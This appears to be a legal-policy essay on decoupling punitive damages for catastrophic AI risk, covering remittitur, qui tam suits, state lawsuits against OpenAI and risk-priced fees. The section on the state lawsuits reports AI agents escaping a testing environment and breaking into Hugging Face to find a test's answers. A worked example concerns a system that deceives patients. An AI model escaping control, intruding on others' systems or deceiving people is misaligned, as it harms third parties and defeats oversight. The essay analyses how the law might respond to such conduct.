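In one case, judges divided an award without any statute. In *Dardinger v. Anthem Blue Cross & Blue Shield* (2002), a man sued an insurer that had refused in bad faith to pay for his late wife's cancer treatment. The jury awarded $2.5 million in compensation and $49 million in punitive damages.

The Ohio Supreme Court thought the punitive award was excessive, so it used remittitur, a procedure in which an American court offers the plaintiff a choice between a smaller award and a new trial. It offered the widower $30 million on the condition that he keep only $10 million. The other $20 million would pay his lawyers, and whatever was left would support cancer research at Ohio State University. The court was split four to three. The majority reasoned that society was the real party to the punitive part of the case. It wanted the money to do some good that could offset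 the harm, while leaving the plaintiff enough that people would keep bringing such suits.

Critics quoted in the press called the decision "radical" and "grotesque". Courts in Alabama, California and Texas had already considered whether judges have the power to divide an award without a statute. A legislature at least has to defend its choice of recipient to voters and can change it later, whereas four judges chose this recipient after the trial, when neither side had reason to expect it.

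The choice was still more sensible than some of the statutory ones, because cancer research is clearly connected to an insurer's refusal to pay for cancer treatment. In the worked case, the corresponding recipient would be research on AI systems that deceive people, which would do more to address the danger than a payment to Georgia's treasury or Indiana's crime victims.

If a court applied the same one-third share to $800 million, the plaintiff would get $267 million, even more than the maximum in Iowa. The method also works only when the court is already reducing an award, because the court attaches the condition to its offer of a smaller sum. If the judges thought $800 million was the correct price for the risk, they would have no smaller sum to offer. They could cut the award just to impose the condition, but the developer would then pay less than the expected cost of the risk.

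### France and Brazil

France and Brazil avoid the plaintiff's windfall by keeping the public's money separate from the plaintiff's compensation from the start. French courts traditionally award only compensation, but in 2025 the legislature added a civil sanction in article 1254 of the Civil Code. A court can impose it on a business that deliberately broke its legal or contractual duties to make an improper gain or saving and harmed several people in similar situations. The public prosecutor, or the government in the administrative courts, must request the sanction. The money goes to a fund that finances group lawsuits, and the victims receive only compensation.

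The sanction depends on the seriousness of the fault and the profit it produced. For a company, the maximum is five times that profit. If the developer in the worked case had made $50 million by deliberately skipping required tests, it would owe at most $250 million, whether it had risked ten lives or 8 billion. A careful developer would owe nothing. Businesses can't insure against the sanction, so the limit on insurance that led Weil to propose punitive damages wouldn't matter here. But because the cap is based on profit, the sanction can't make a company pay for a risk far larger than its profit.

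Brazil's system suits risks imposed on everyone much better. A 1985 law lets prosecutors, public bodies and certain associations sue over harm to the environment, consumers and other shared interests. Brazilian law recognizes diffuse rights, which belong to an indefinite number of people and can't be divided among them. Damages for violating such a right go to a public fund for repairing the same kind of harm. People with injuries of their own can still claim compensation, and their claims take priority if there isn't enough money for both.

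Under this approach, the patient in the worked case would sue for her $1 million, and someone else would sue over the danger to the public. She would have no windfall to give back because the second claim was never hers. The court would still have to decide whether a catastrophe that didn't happen had violated anyone's rights. Brazil also has no rule that sets damages by multiplying a probability by the number of lives at stake. The patient would receive nothing extra for exposing the danger. In Brazil, public prosecutors bring most of these cases.

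## The view that the plaintiff earns the money by suing for the public

American law often relies on private people to bring the kind of case that prosecutors bring in Brazil, and sometimes pays them for it. A private attorney general is a private person who enforces the law for the public by suing, usually for a financial reward. If the plaintiff in the worked case has done this job, some or all of the $800 million could be a fee she earned rather than a windfall.

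### Where the idea comes from

The phrase comes from a dispute over a 1942 federal order that raised the minimum price of some coal sold in New York by 20 cents a ton. A trade association whose members bought a lot of coal asked a court to overturn the increase. The government replied that consumers could never challenge a price order in court, even an unlawful one. An official called the Consumers' Counsel represented them, and he had chosen not to sue.

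Judge Jerome Frank (1943), in *Associated Industries of New York State, Inc. v. Ickes*, let the association's case go ahead. Congress can tell the Attorney General to sue an official who exceeds his powers, and Frank saw nothing in the Constitution to stop it from giving the same job to anyone else, "even if the sole purpose is to vindicate the public interest". He called people with this authority "private Attorney Generals".

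The coal buyers sued for cheaper coal rather than a reward, but Frank compared them to informers under a federal fraud law, who could sue on the government's behalf and at that time kept half of what they recovered. Statutes authorized both kinds of suit. No statute authorizes an injured patient to sue over the danger of extinction, so if courts adopted Weil's formula on their own, she would be acting for the public without statutory authority.

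### Why she might deserve to be paid

Unless someone sues, the developer pays nothing for the risk it took. Everyone alive would benefit from a successful case, but each person would rather someone else brought it. Whoever sues may spend years on the case, let the developer's lawyers go through her medical records, and end up with nothing. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who accused her employer of defrauding Medicare, sued in 2019, and seven years later the courts were still arguing about whether she had the right to sue. A judge dismissed her case in 2024, and the Eleventh Circuit revived it in *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026).

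A plaintiff can also uncover facts that regulators lack. If her lawyers obtain the developer's test results and find that the system often deceives people to achieve its goals, other hospitals can stop using it.

On this view, the plaintiff doesn't have to claim the excess as damages for a wrong, which answers Weinrib's objection that she has no right to damages beyond the wrong done to her. The developer owes the money to the public for endangering it, and the public pays her for collecting it. Similarly, no one calls it a windfall when a debt collector recovers $800 million for a client and keeps some of it as his commission, even though nobody owed him that money.

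If the public were the plaintiff's client, it would not let him keep the whole award. People who provide a valuable service rarely receive its full value. A surgeon who saves a life doesn't charge the $10 million at which regulators value it. In *Governor Schwarzenegger Pumps Up Tort Reform*, Sharkey (2004) accepted that a plaintiff and her lawyer might deserve part of a punitive award for bringing a case in the public interest, but asked why they should get all of it when other people suffered most of the harm.

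### What the False Claims Act pays

Congress already lets private people earn money for a similar service. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly cheats the federal government owes three times its loss, plus penalties. A private person who knows about the fraud, called a relator, can sue in the government's name and keep a percentage of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013), such suits were once common, but in federal law they survived only in this act and in laws protecting Native Americans.

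The relator files her complaint in secret and gives the government substantially all the important evidence she has. The government gets at least 60 days to investigate. It can then take over the case or leave her to run it. Her share, set by the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance § 3730*, depends on what happens next:

| Situation | Relator's share | Share of $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Government takes over | 15–25%, depending on how much she contributed | $120–200 million |
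| Government takes over, but the case rests mainly on public information from other sources | At most 10% | Up to $80 million |
| Relator runs the case herself | 25–30% | $200–240 million |

A losing defendant also pays the plaintiff's reasonable legal fees and expenses. If she planned the fraud, a judge can reduce her share, and she gets nothing if a court convicts her for her part in it. An AI statute would need similar limits for people who got themselves hurt on purpose.

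These shares attract plenty of lawsuits. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits that year, and such suits accounted for over $5.3 billion of the year's settlements and judgments. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the government hasn't collected all of the total, which includes judgments still on appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against Janssen Pharmaceuticals. People are evidently willing to sue for much less than the full amount, though the figures don't show how many would sue for 5%.

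A percentage that works for fraud cases could be far too generous for catastrophic risk. A relator sues over the government's whole loss, so the closest equivalent would be one patient suing for the entire $80 billion. Even the minimum share of 15% would then give her $12 billion.

Unlike the plaintiff in the worked case, a relator needs no injury of her own, and she often has inside knowledge. Zafirov worked for one of the companies she sued. The patient knows that the system lied to her and that she got ill, but probably not how the developer tested it or what its engineers were worried about. An engineer who knows those things can't bring a tort suit, because the system hasn't injured him. If the $800 million is payment for information, he has a better claim to it than she does. The public benefits when her injury gets the case into court and her lawyers can demand the documents, but being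 injured isn't a service.

### California's Private Attorneys General Act

California has a similar law for employment cases, but it pays everyone affected as well as the person who sues. Farella Braun + Martel's *PAGA Amendments* explains that, since 2004, an employee has been able to stand in for the state's Labor Commissioner and collect civil penalties for labor-law violations, originally $100 or $200 each. Weintraub Tobin's *CA’s DIR Issues Frequently Asked Questions Related to PAGA* says that she has to notify a state agency before she sues.

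The agency used to receive 75% of the penalties and the affected employees 25%. A 2024 reform changed the split to 65% and 35%, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts PAGA Reform; November Repeal Initiative To Come Off Ballot* (2024). The new shares apply when the employee gave notice on or after June 19, 2024. If an employer pays $1 million in penalties for mistreating 100 employees equally, the agency gets $650,000 and each employee gets $3,500.

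If this split were used for AI, the amount each person received would depend on whom the legislature counted as affected. Out of $80 billion, $28 billion would go to the people affected. If only the injured patients counted, each would receive 280 times her loss. If all 8 billion people in danger counted, each would receive $3.50, and the plaintiff would need another way to pay her lawyers.

California also narrowed the right to sue. Previously, an employee could seek penalties for violations that only her colleagues had experienced. CDF Labor Law (2024) explains that an employee with a private lawyer can now seek penalties only for violations she experienced personally, though nonprofit legal organizations can still bring broader cases. So even under a statute named after private attorneys general, plaintiffs must now mostly have experienced the violations they sue over.

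### The bedbug case

Some injuries are so small that nobody would sue over them for compensation alone. In November 2000, bedbugs bit a brother and sister staying at a Motel 6 in downtown Chicago. The motel had known about the bugs for two years and had refused its exterminator's offer to spray every room for $500. By the time the two guests arrived, staff were renting out rooms they had marked as unfit and had instructions to call the bugs "ticks". A jury awarded each guest $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages.

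In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.*, the motel's owner argued that the Constitution allowed no more than $20,000 in punitive damages for each of the two guests who sued. Judge Richard Posner (2003) upheld the full awards. Under the owner's limit, the guests could have won at most $50,000 together, including compensatory damages. Posner thought they might have had difficulty finding a lawyer to take the case for the usual 33–40%, especially against a rich company that could make the lawsuit expensive. At one-third, the lawyer would have earned less than $17,000 for winning and nothing for losing. A third of the actual awards, which totaled $382,000, is about $127,000.

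Posner had other reasons for upholding the punitive damages. The motel may have profited by hiding the infestation from guests who therefore never sued, which is the economists' usual reason for punitive damages. He also noticed that each guest received $191,000 in total and that the motel had 191 rooms, so the jury had probably set each award at $1,000 a room. If so, each award included money for 190 rooms where neither guest had stayed.

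This seems to help the patient in the worked case, but Posner said the reasons for extra damages "fade" when the injuries are huge economic ones, such as billion-dollar oil spills. In the State Farm case, he noted that the Campbells' $1 million in compensation had greatly reduced their need for a huge punitive award. The patient also has $1 million in compensatory damages. If she were suing over an ordinary medical injury, a lawyer could earn about $333,000 by winning, which might well be enough to get one to take the case.

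A case about extinction would cost the plaintiff much more to bring than a case about bedbugs. Her lawyers would have to pay experts to test the system and estimate what it might have done, and the developer would pay other experts to rebut them. So even though her injury is 200 times as large, in money, as a bedbug victim's, Posner's reasoning supports an award large enough to make the case worth bringing, but no larger.

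### How much is enough

Someone deciding whether to finance the case has to consider what it will cost and how likely it is to succeed. If C is the cost of suing and q is the chance of winning, the reward that breaks even is:

R = C / q

Suppose the case costs $20 million and has a 20% chance of success. R is then $100 million. An investor who backs five such cases spends $100 million and, on average, wins one and gets his money back. The plaintiff's $1 million in compensation can count toward the total, so she needs $99 million in punitive damages. The full $800 million is about eight times as much.

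If the developer had to reimburse a successful plaintiff's costs, as under the False Claims Act, she would recover $20 million and need only $80 million more. The investor would still need that $80 million to cover the four cases he expects to lose.

Investors will want more than to break even, since they could earn a return elsewhere. If they put up the $20 million at the start, wait seven years and want 10% a year, the reward would have to be about $195 million. The plaintiff will also want to be paid for her time and trouble, but even $5 million wouldn't change the total much.

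| Cost of the case | Chance of winning | Wait | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | Ignored | $40 million |
| $20 million | 20% | Ignored | $100 million |
| $20 million | 20% | Seven years at 10% | $195 million |
| $100 million | 20% | Ignored | $500 million |
| $20 million | 2.5% | Ignored | $800 million |

A defender of the full award could fairly say that $20 million is too low an estimate of the cost of suing a developer with $80 billion at stake. If the suit cost $160 million and had a 20% chance of winning, the plaintiff would need the entire $800 million to break even. The long odds in the last row are a worse reason for a large reward, because the public shouldn't normally want to encourage lawsuits that win only one time in 40.

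This calculation doesn't include the probability of extinction. Under Weil's formula, her award rises and falls with that probability, though her lawyers' work would stay much the same. If the probability fell to one in a billion, she would get only $800,000 in punitive damages, which wouldn't pay for the experts. The total charge for the risk would then be $80 million, and spending $20 million for a one-in-five chance of collecting it wouldn't be worthwhile for anyone.

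The formula also pays people who did none of the work. If 100 patients had each lost $1 million, each would be entitled to $800 million, including those who copied the first patient's complaint and reused her evidence. A patient with a $2 million injury would get $1.6 billion for copying the same complaint. An award that depends on the size of the injury may serve other purposes, but it is poorly suited to paying for legal work.

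A reward based on cost and risk is hard to set after the trial. The judge has to guess how likely the case was to succeed when it began, and a winning case tends to look stronger in hindsight. Setting the reward separately for each case would also pay the most for the least promising ones. A legislature could avoid both problems by choosing one amount in advance for all catastrophic-risk cases and adjusting it if too few or too many people sued.

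A flat percentage is simpler, but like Iowa's 25%, it can give the plaintiff too little in a small case and far too much in a huge one. Sharkey's column discussed a 2004 proposal by Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, for the state to take 75% of punitive damages. If the bedbug victims had kept only 25% of their punitive awards, they would have received $103,000 together instead of $382,000, and they might have had trouble finding a lawyer.

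### Nobody appointed her

Unlike a prosecutor, the plaintiff is not accountable to voters or to someone they elected. She chooses her own target, and she might be suing out of anger or because a rival developer is paying her lawyers. It is unclear why she should decide how to enforce a claim that belongs to everyone.

Companies accused of fraud have turned this complaint into a constitutional argument. The Appointments Clause requires the President to appoint officers of the United States. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a federal judge in Florida twice ruled that relators are officers who unlawfully appoint themselves. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in Zafirov's case on September 1, 2026, because an officer holds a continuing position, while a relator works on a single case, gets paid only if it succeeds and has no successor. The judges compared her to a surgeon the government had paid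 per examination to check pension applicants. The Supreme Court had held in 1879 that he wasn't an officer.

The judges left open whether the False Claims Act gives away too much of the President's power to enforce the law. Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests* suggests the ruling may do little to stop constitutional challenges. The Appointments Clause covers only federal officers, so a patient suing under state tort law wouldn't have this problem, but she would still be unaccountable.

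The best reply is that the government can supervise the plaintiff. Brook Jackson spent about two weeks as a regional director at Ventavia, which ran some of the trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported problems at the sites to the US Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day. In 2021 she sued both companies and another contractor as a relator. The government declined to take part at first, then intervened to end the case, arguing that it lacked merit and conflicted with public-health policy. Judge Don Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, upheld the dismissal. He wrote that the act lets private citizens litigate for the government, but "the claims remain the Government's to control".

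An AI statute could likewise require the plaintiff to notify a regulator, who could take over the claim for the risk to the public or ask a judge to dismiss it. She could still pursue her own $1 million, since people don't need to be appointed to sue over their own injuries.

Government supervision would weaken one of the main reasons for having private attorneys general. A government that depends on a developer's systems may not want the developer to lose $80 billion. In Jackson's case, the government had agreed to buy 100 million doses of the vaccine. The New York coal buyers also had an official to represent them, but they went to court themselves because he wouldn't. A judge should therefore at least hear the plaintiff's objections before letting the government drop the public's claim, as the False Claims Act requires.

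### She might sell the public's claim cheaply

As with any decoupled award, both sides could gain from a private settlement. A plaintiff with a 20% chance of winning a $100 million reward would gain by accepting $60 million to drop the suit, but the public would get nothing.

The False Claims Act makes such a deal difficult. A relator can't drop her case unless the court and the Attorney General agree in writing. If she settles, she keeps only a percentage of the settlement and the rest goes to the government. If the government settles over her objection, a judge has to hold a hearing and find the terms fair, adequate and reasonable, which protects against officials who give the claim away.

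These rules are easier to evade in a tort case, because the developer could pay the patient $60 million and describe it all as compensation for her own injury. A relator who lost nothing can't describe a payment that way. A judge reviewing the patient's settlement would need to check the stated compensation against her medical bills, lost earnings and other evidence of what she suffered, and treat the excess as public money.

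Even an honest plaintiff could settle for too little if her reward were fixed. Once she was sure of $100 million, she would have no financial reason to reject a $150 million settlement and fight for $800 million. Paying her a percentage of the recovery would give her a reason to fight for more, but at the rates used for fraud, her payment would again be a windfall. The legislature could instead pay her a fixed sum for the cost and risk of suing, plus perhaps 2% of whatever the public received. If the public received $700 million, her extra payment would be $14 million.

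### The first to sue might take the whole reward

Under the False Claims Act, once one relator has filed a case, only the government can bring another based on the same facts. If an AI statute copied this rule, the patient who sued first could collect the entire reward while someone with worse injuries was still in the hospital. Lawyers would also be tempted to file before they understood what had happened.

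But the other patients would keep their claims for compensation, and they aren't entitled to be paid for work they didn't do. A race to file also has some value while a dangerous system is still in use, since the public benefits from hearing about it sooner. Requiring the first plaintiff to hand over her evidence at the start, as relators must, would discourage her from filing an empty complaint. If several patients investigated together, or separately found different parts of the evidence, a judge could divide the reward by contribution.

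Ordinary tort law has the opposite problem, because one patient's suit doesn't stop the next patient from suing. Sharkey notes that when a jury sets one plaintiff's punitive damages on the scale of a class action, the defendant doesn't get a class action's protections. The developer could pay for the whole risk in the first case and then face the same demand in the second. Weil's formula avoids double charging by giving each plaintiff only a share of the $80 billion, but many plaintiffs could still collect for the same service. If each of 100 patients received a $100 million reward, the public would pay $10 billion for a danger that one of them exposed.

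## The view that public authorities should collect instead

People who want public authorities to collect would have the patient in the worked case sue for her $1 million and the government charge the developer for the danger to everyone. Traffic law works the same way. If a driver speeds past a school and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue him for her broken arm and the state can fine him for speeding. Neither the cyclist nor the parents of the children he endangered get the fine, even if the police only noticed the driver because he hit her.

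Those who want public authorities to collect can argue that a risk shared by everyone is a public matter. Each person's stake in the $80 billion is about $10, and no patient has the authority to settle the claim for everyone else. People also expect governments to decide how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of new medicines. Weil accepts something similar for smog, which is more concentrated than the risk of extinction. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told Filan that tort law works well for concentrated harms, but that a gasoline tax may be better when nearly everyone suffers a little.

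A government could charge for the risk, or prevent it, in several ways:

| Method | Who pays | When | Who receives the money | Cost to the developer in the worked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | A developer that broke the law | After the violation | The government | Depends on the number of violations |
| Risk-priced fee | Every developer above a certain size | At each training run | The government, which spends it on safety research | $80 billion, if experts put the risk at one in a million |
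| Safety regulation | Every regulated developer | Before release | Nobody | The cost of testing and safeguards |

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents got into five customer datasets.

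This is a near-miss, or close to one. The known damage was small, but the agents broke into another company's computers to complete a task, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and asks the court to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

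A public nuisance claim suits a near-miss because it concerns the danger to the public rather than one person's losses. It might even cover incidents that a private plaintiff couldn't sue over. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database. No data is damaged or lost, but the company has to spend a lot of money protecting itself. He thinks tort law currently gives that company no remedy.

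The penalties, however, have little to do with the size of the catastrophe. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI has told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a judge counted each incident as one violation, the total would be about $400,000. California would need to prove 16 million violations to reach $80 billion. It might prove many more violations by counting OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements to customers, but that number would depend on how many people OpenAI misled, not on how dangerous its agents were. California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the violations, though an experimental model that is not for sale may not have earned any.

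Other states' demands have the same limitation. Florida sued in June, before the Hugging Face attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. Eight more states sued in October, mostly over harm to children and other users but also over the escaped agents. Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that Idaho seeks $5,000 per violation.

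States can obtain large sums. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. But a penalty for each violation gives a developer no reason to care whether an escaped agent could have killed ten people or 8 billion.

The orders the states want could do more to reduce the danger. Idaho has asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models outside secure environments, and Iowa wants new tests to stop until outside experts have verified the safeguards. Nobody receives money from such an order, so even a private plaintiff can seek one without a windfall. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, asks for an injunction against five AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

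### The model bill

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would allow both lawsuits by injured people, individually or in class actions, and civil penalties sought by attorneys general. It would also void contracts that push a developer's liability onto smaller companies. A developer that published its model's weights (the numbers needed to run or modify it) would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm.

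The bill wouldn't cover a typical near-miss, because its strict liability begins only when a model has caused catastrophic harm. If the $100 million of harm in the worked case fell on 100 patients who survived, it would be below every threshold in the bill. The Hugging Face attack, with its five datasets, seems to be below them too. If the trial had seriously injured 500 patients, the bill would apply, but their claims would be for their injuries, not for the risk of extinction.

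The bill leaves existing law in place, so patients below the threshold could still sue for negligence. A legislature that wanted to charge for near-misses could keep the high threshold for private suits and let the attorney general seek a penalty based on the expected harm of the catastrophe. This would be Weil's charge, collected by a public authority instead of the plaintiff.

### A fee for uninsurable risks

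Cristian Trout proposes collecting the money much earlier. His paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* describes a scheme in which the government would promise to cover losses too large for private insurers, and every developer whose models used more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pay for that cover.

A government agency would first estimate how much harm various disasters would do. Then, perhaps once a year, it would ask experts, including the developers, how likely a model of a given size was to cause each disaster within a given period. The agency would multiply each probability by the corresponding harm and base the fee for each training run on the results. If the experts agreed that the system in the worked case had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the fee would be $80 billion.

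Charging in advance has a big advantage over suing, because a developer too poor to pay an $80 billion judgment would have to find the money before training the model or not train it.

To give the experts a reason to answer carefully and honestly, Trout would pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives their own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Answers that prove more common than predicted are rewarded. If respondents expect 20% of the group to call a disaster likely and 40% do, those who called it likely get a bonus. The method relies on the idea that people who sincerely hold an opinion tend to think others underestimate how common it is, so they expect to earn the most by answering honestly. This works only if they expect most of the others to be honest too.

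Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests making the bonus large enough to outweigh that incentive, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second option would prevent a developer from lowering its own fee by lying, but several developers could agree to understate the risk for one another. He would fine developers heavily for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

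Trout thinks the fee would send a clearer signal than punitive damages. Courts would estimate the risk case by case, without much of the available information, and their estimates would vary widely. A developer might then decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than good safety research. With the fee, developers would know the price beforehand, and the survey would list the disasters the government was charging for.

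The strength of this argument depends on the survey questions. Trout criticizes the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government cover, because the government multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, which gave operators no reason to be careful once they had chosen the plant's size. But he recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Two developers that used the same amount would pay the same fee, even if one had spent a year making its model safe, unless the survey covered each developer's precautions. He mentions individual fees, and without them the plan would reward developers only for building smaller models.

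He also expects less litigation, which seems right. The patients would still sue over their own injuries, and a developer charged an $80 billion fee would probably challenge it in court. But that dispute should cost less than a hundred trials in which experts argue about the probability of extinction.

The fees would pay for safety research, with the government adding money to projects that several developers chose to support. The survey would show developers which risks were raising their fees, giving them a reason to choose projects that reduced those risks. Trout thinks officials would need to do little vetting. He accepts that both the survey method and the funding formula need more testing.

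The government's promise of cover would be worthless after human extinction, but Trout notes that one can also see the scheme as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to other people. Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, has since proposed an insurance mandate for catastrophic risks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The mandate is designed to encourage a specialized insurer for the largest developers, preferably one they own together. Their premiums would then go to the insurer, not the government.

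### Liability and unwelcome evidence

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating the dangers of their own systems. A developer that tests carefully can use its records to show that it took reasonable care, but a plaintiff can use the same records to help prove that the system caused her injury and that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. For example, testing whether a system will deceive patients may create the best evidence against the developer.

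Makers of drugs and chemicals have the same temptation, but regulators can often require them to test their products and report the results. Ramakrishnan thinks AI is more worrying because it has no comparable regulatory regime and society depends on a few developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

Awards scaled to catastrophe would make the problem worse, since an internal memo that raised the estimated probability of extinction from one in a million to one in 100,000 could add $720 billion to the developer's bill. Weil's formula partly guards against this because it uses the information the developer had or should have had, so deliberate ignorance isn't a defense. But it is hard to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

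Sending the money to the government wouldn't solve this problem, because if every incident could become a violation, a developer has a reason to disclose as few as possible. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. Trout's fee could also discourage disclosure, since a developer that publishes alarming results might see its next fee go up.

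Ramakrishnan considers making developers pay extra damages if they injure someone and have failed to investigate or disclose the harm. The money could go to "the plaintiff or the government", and his argument doesn't depend on which. But he doubts changes to liability would be enough. He also worries that a developer expecting a ruinous judgment might take even greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive.

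He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check before anyone gets hurt. In 2024, he thought detailed regulation might be premature and recommended building on tort law instead. He changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

Regulation of this kind avoids the windfall completely because it doesn't create damages for anyone to claim. A regulator might fine companies that broke the rules, but it wouldn't need to set the fine at the expected cost of extinction. But a developer can follow all the rules and still impose a one-in-a-million risk on everyone without paying for it.

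### Weil's replies

Weil's answer to the regulators is that nobody knows which rules would make AI safe. Even the leading developers don't know, he told Filan, and he doesn't expect Congress to do better. Liability leaves the problem to the companies with the most expertise. If a developer thinks its system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, Weil wants it to consider waiting six months for better tools, a delay that regulators may not have thought to require. A court must estimate how large the risk was, but it can do so without knowing how to reduce it.

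He doesn't reject regulation. For example, he would let a regulator decide how much liability insurance a developer needs and leave insurers to judge whether the system is safe enough to cover. But he wants any new law to say explicitly that following its rules doesn't protect a company from being sued.

Weil argues against a fee because he thinks the government can't measure the risk early enough. A carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whoever emits it. But two AI systems of the same size can be very different, and it is hard to tell which is more dangerous until one has hurt someone. He adds that if officials could measure the risk at deployment, they could simply decide whether to allow the system.

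This reply is a problem for his own proposal, because his formula also depends on the risk at deployment. If experts can't estimate that probability for a survey, they may not be able to estimate it much better for a jury.

The accident makes the task easier, because investigators then know which of a hundred systems to examine and the plaintiff's lawyers can demand the developer's records. An official can also wait for an accident, but may struggle to get the records. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

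Weil's two replies are therefore good reasons to charge developers after a near-miss, at least until people understand the risks better, but not to pay the patient. An attorney general could bring the claim after the same accident, using the same formula and experts, and leave her with $1 million.

### Whether the windfall disappears

If the government collects the damages, the plaintiff gets no windfall. Weinrib's objection no longer applies either, because the government isn't claiming the $80 billion as repair for a wrong done to one patient.

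But a government can also collect a windfall, as Georgia's treasury might have done in the Ford case. Only $390 million of the $80 billion is for the risk to California's 39 million residents, so if the state collected the full amount, nearly all of it would be for the danger to other people. If all 50 states collected the full amount for the same risk, the developer would owe $4 trillion.

The federal government would be a better collector because it could charge once for the whole country, although most of the people at risk live in other countries. Simply moving the $80 billion from the patients to a treasury would not deal with most of the remaining unfairness, but spending it on safety research would.

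## Whether a shared risk wrongs the plaintiff

The plaintiff in the worked case was one of the 8 billion people the developer put in danger. If the developer wronged her by endangering her, some of the $800 million could be damages for that wrong, and the windfall would be smaller than it looks. The size of the reduction would depend on how much her exposure to the risk was worth in damages.

### What her own exposure is worth

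The plaintiff faced a one-in-a-million chance of losing a life valued at $10 million, an expected loss of $10. Regulators derive the $10 million figure from what people would pay to avoid small risks like this one. If each of a million people would pay $10 to get rid of a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death.

The plaintiff might object that extinction is worse than an ordinary death because she would also lose her children, her friends and everything she hoped would outlast her. She might therefore have demanded at least $10,000 to accept the risk. But the rest of the population could say the same. At $10,000 each, the risk to everyone would be valued at $80 trillion, and her share would still be one part in 8 billion.

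Even if the developer had been certain to kill her, her own claim would be for $10 million, an eightieth of the punitive award. Under existing tort law, she would probably recover less than $10 for the risk she actually faced, because the law mostly ignores the value of a person's life to that person.

### Is being at risk a harm?

Philosophers disagree about whether she is owed even the $10. Suppose she first hears about the risk of extinction at the trial, years after the developer shut the system down. She had slept normally and changed none of her plans. It isn't obvious that the developer harmed her by exposing her to that risk.

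Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that a risk can be a harm in itself. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, traces Finkelstein's view to the idea that people want not to be at risk, and that a person's life goes worse when she doesn't get what she wants, even if she doesn't know it. On this view, the developer frustrated the plaintiff's desire for safety and so harmed her, presumably by about $10.

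Bowen replies that people usually want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid injuries. He borrows the example of Dan, who hopes for snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes skiing, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, the plaintiff wanted to be safe from extinction because she wanted to stay alive, and she did stay alive.

Bowen also thinks counting risk as harm gives the wrong totals. Suppose two people get the same electric shock, one after running a 50% risk of it and the other after a 25% risk. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm and each risk counts at its expected value, the first person has suffered 150 units and the second 125. Most people would say the two suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that an injury absorbs the harm of the risk, which leaves both totals at 100. But Bowen points out that the same shock would then have made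 the first person worse off by 50 units and the second by 75.

Finkelstein's answer at least fits how courts would treat the plaintiff's illness. She gets $1 million for falling ill and nothing extra for having been likely to. The answer does not reduce her $10 for the extinction risk, because the extinction never happened and so couldn't absorb the harm of the risk.

Most writers side with Bowen. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a version of the desire-based view but calls it widely unpopular. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, finds no good case for making people pay for risk alone, whether the aim of private law is welfare or justice.

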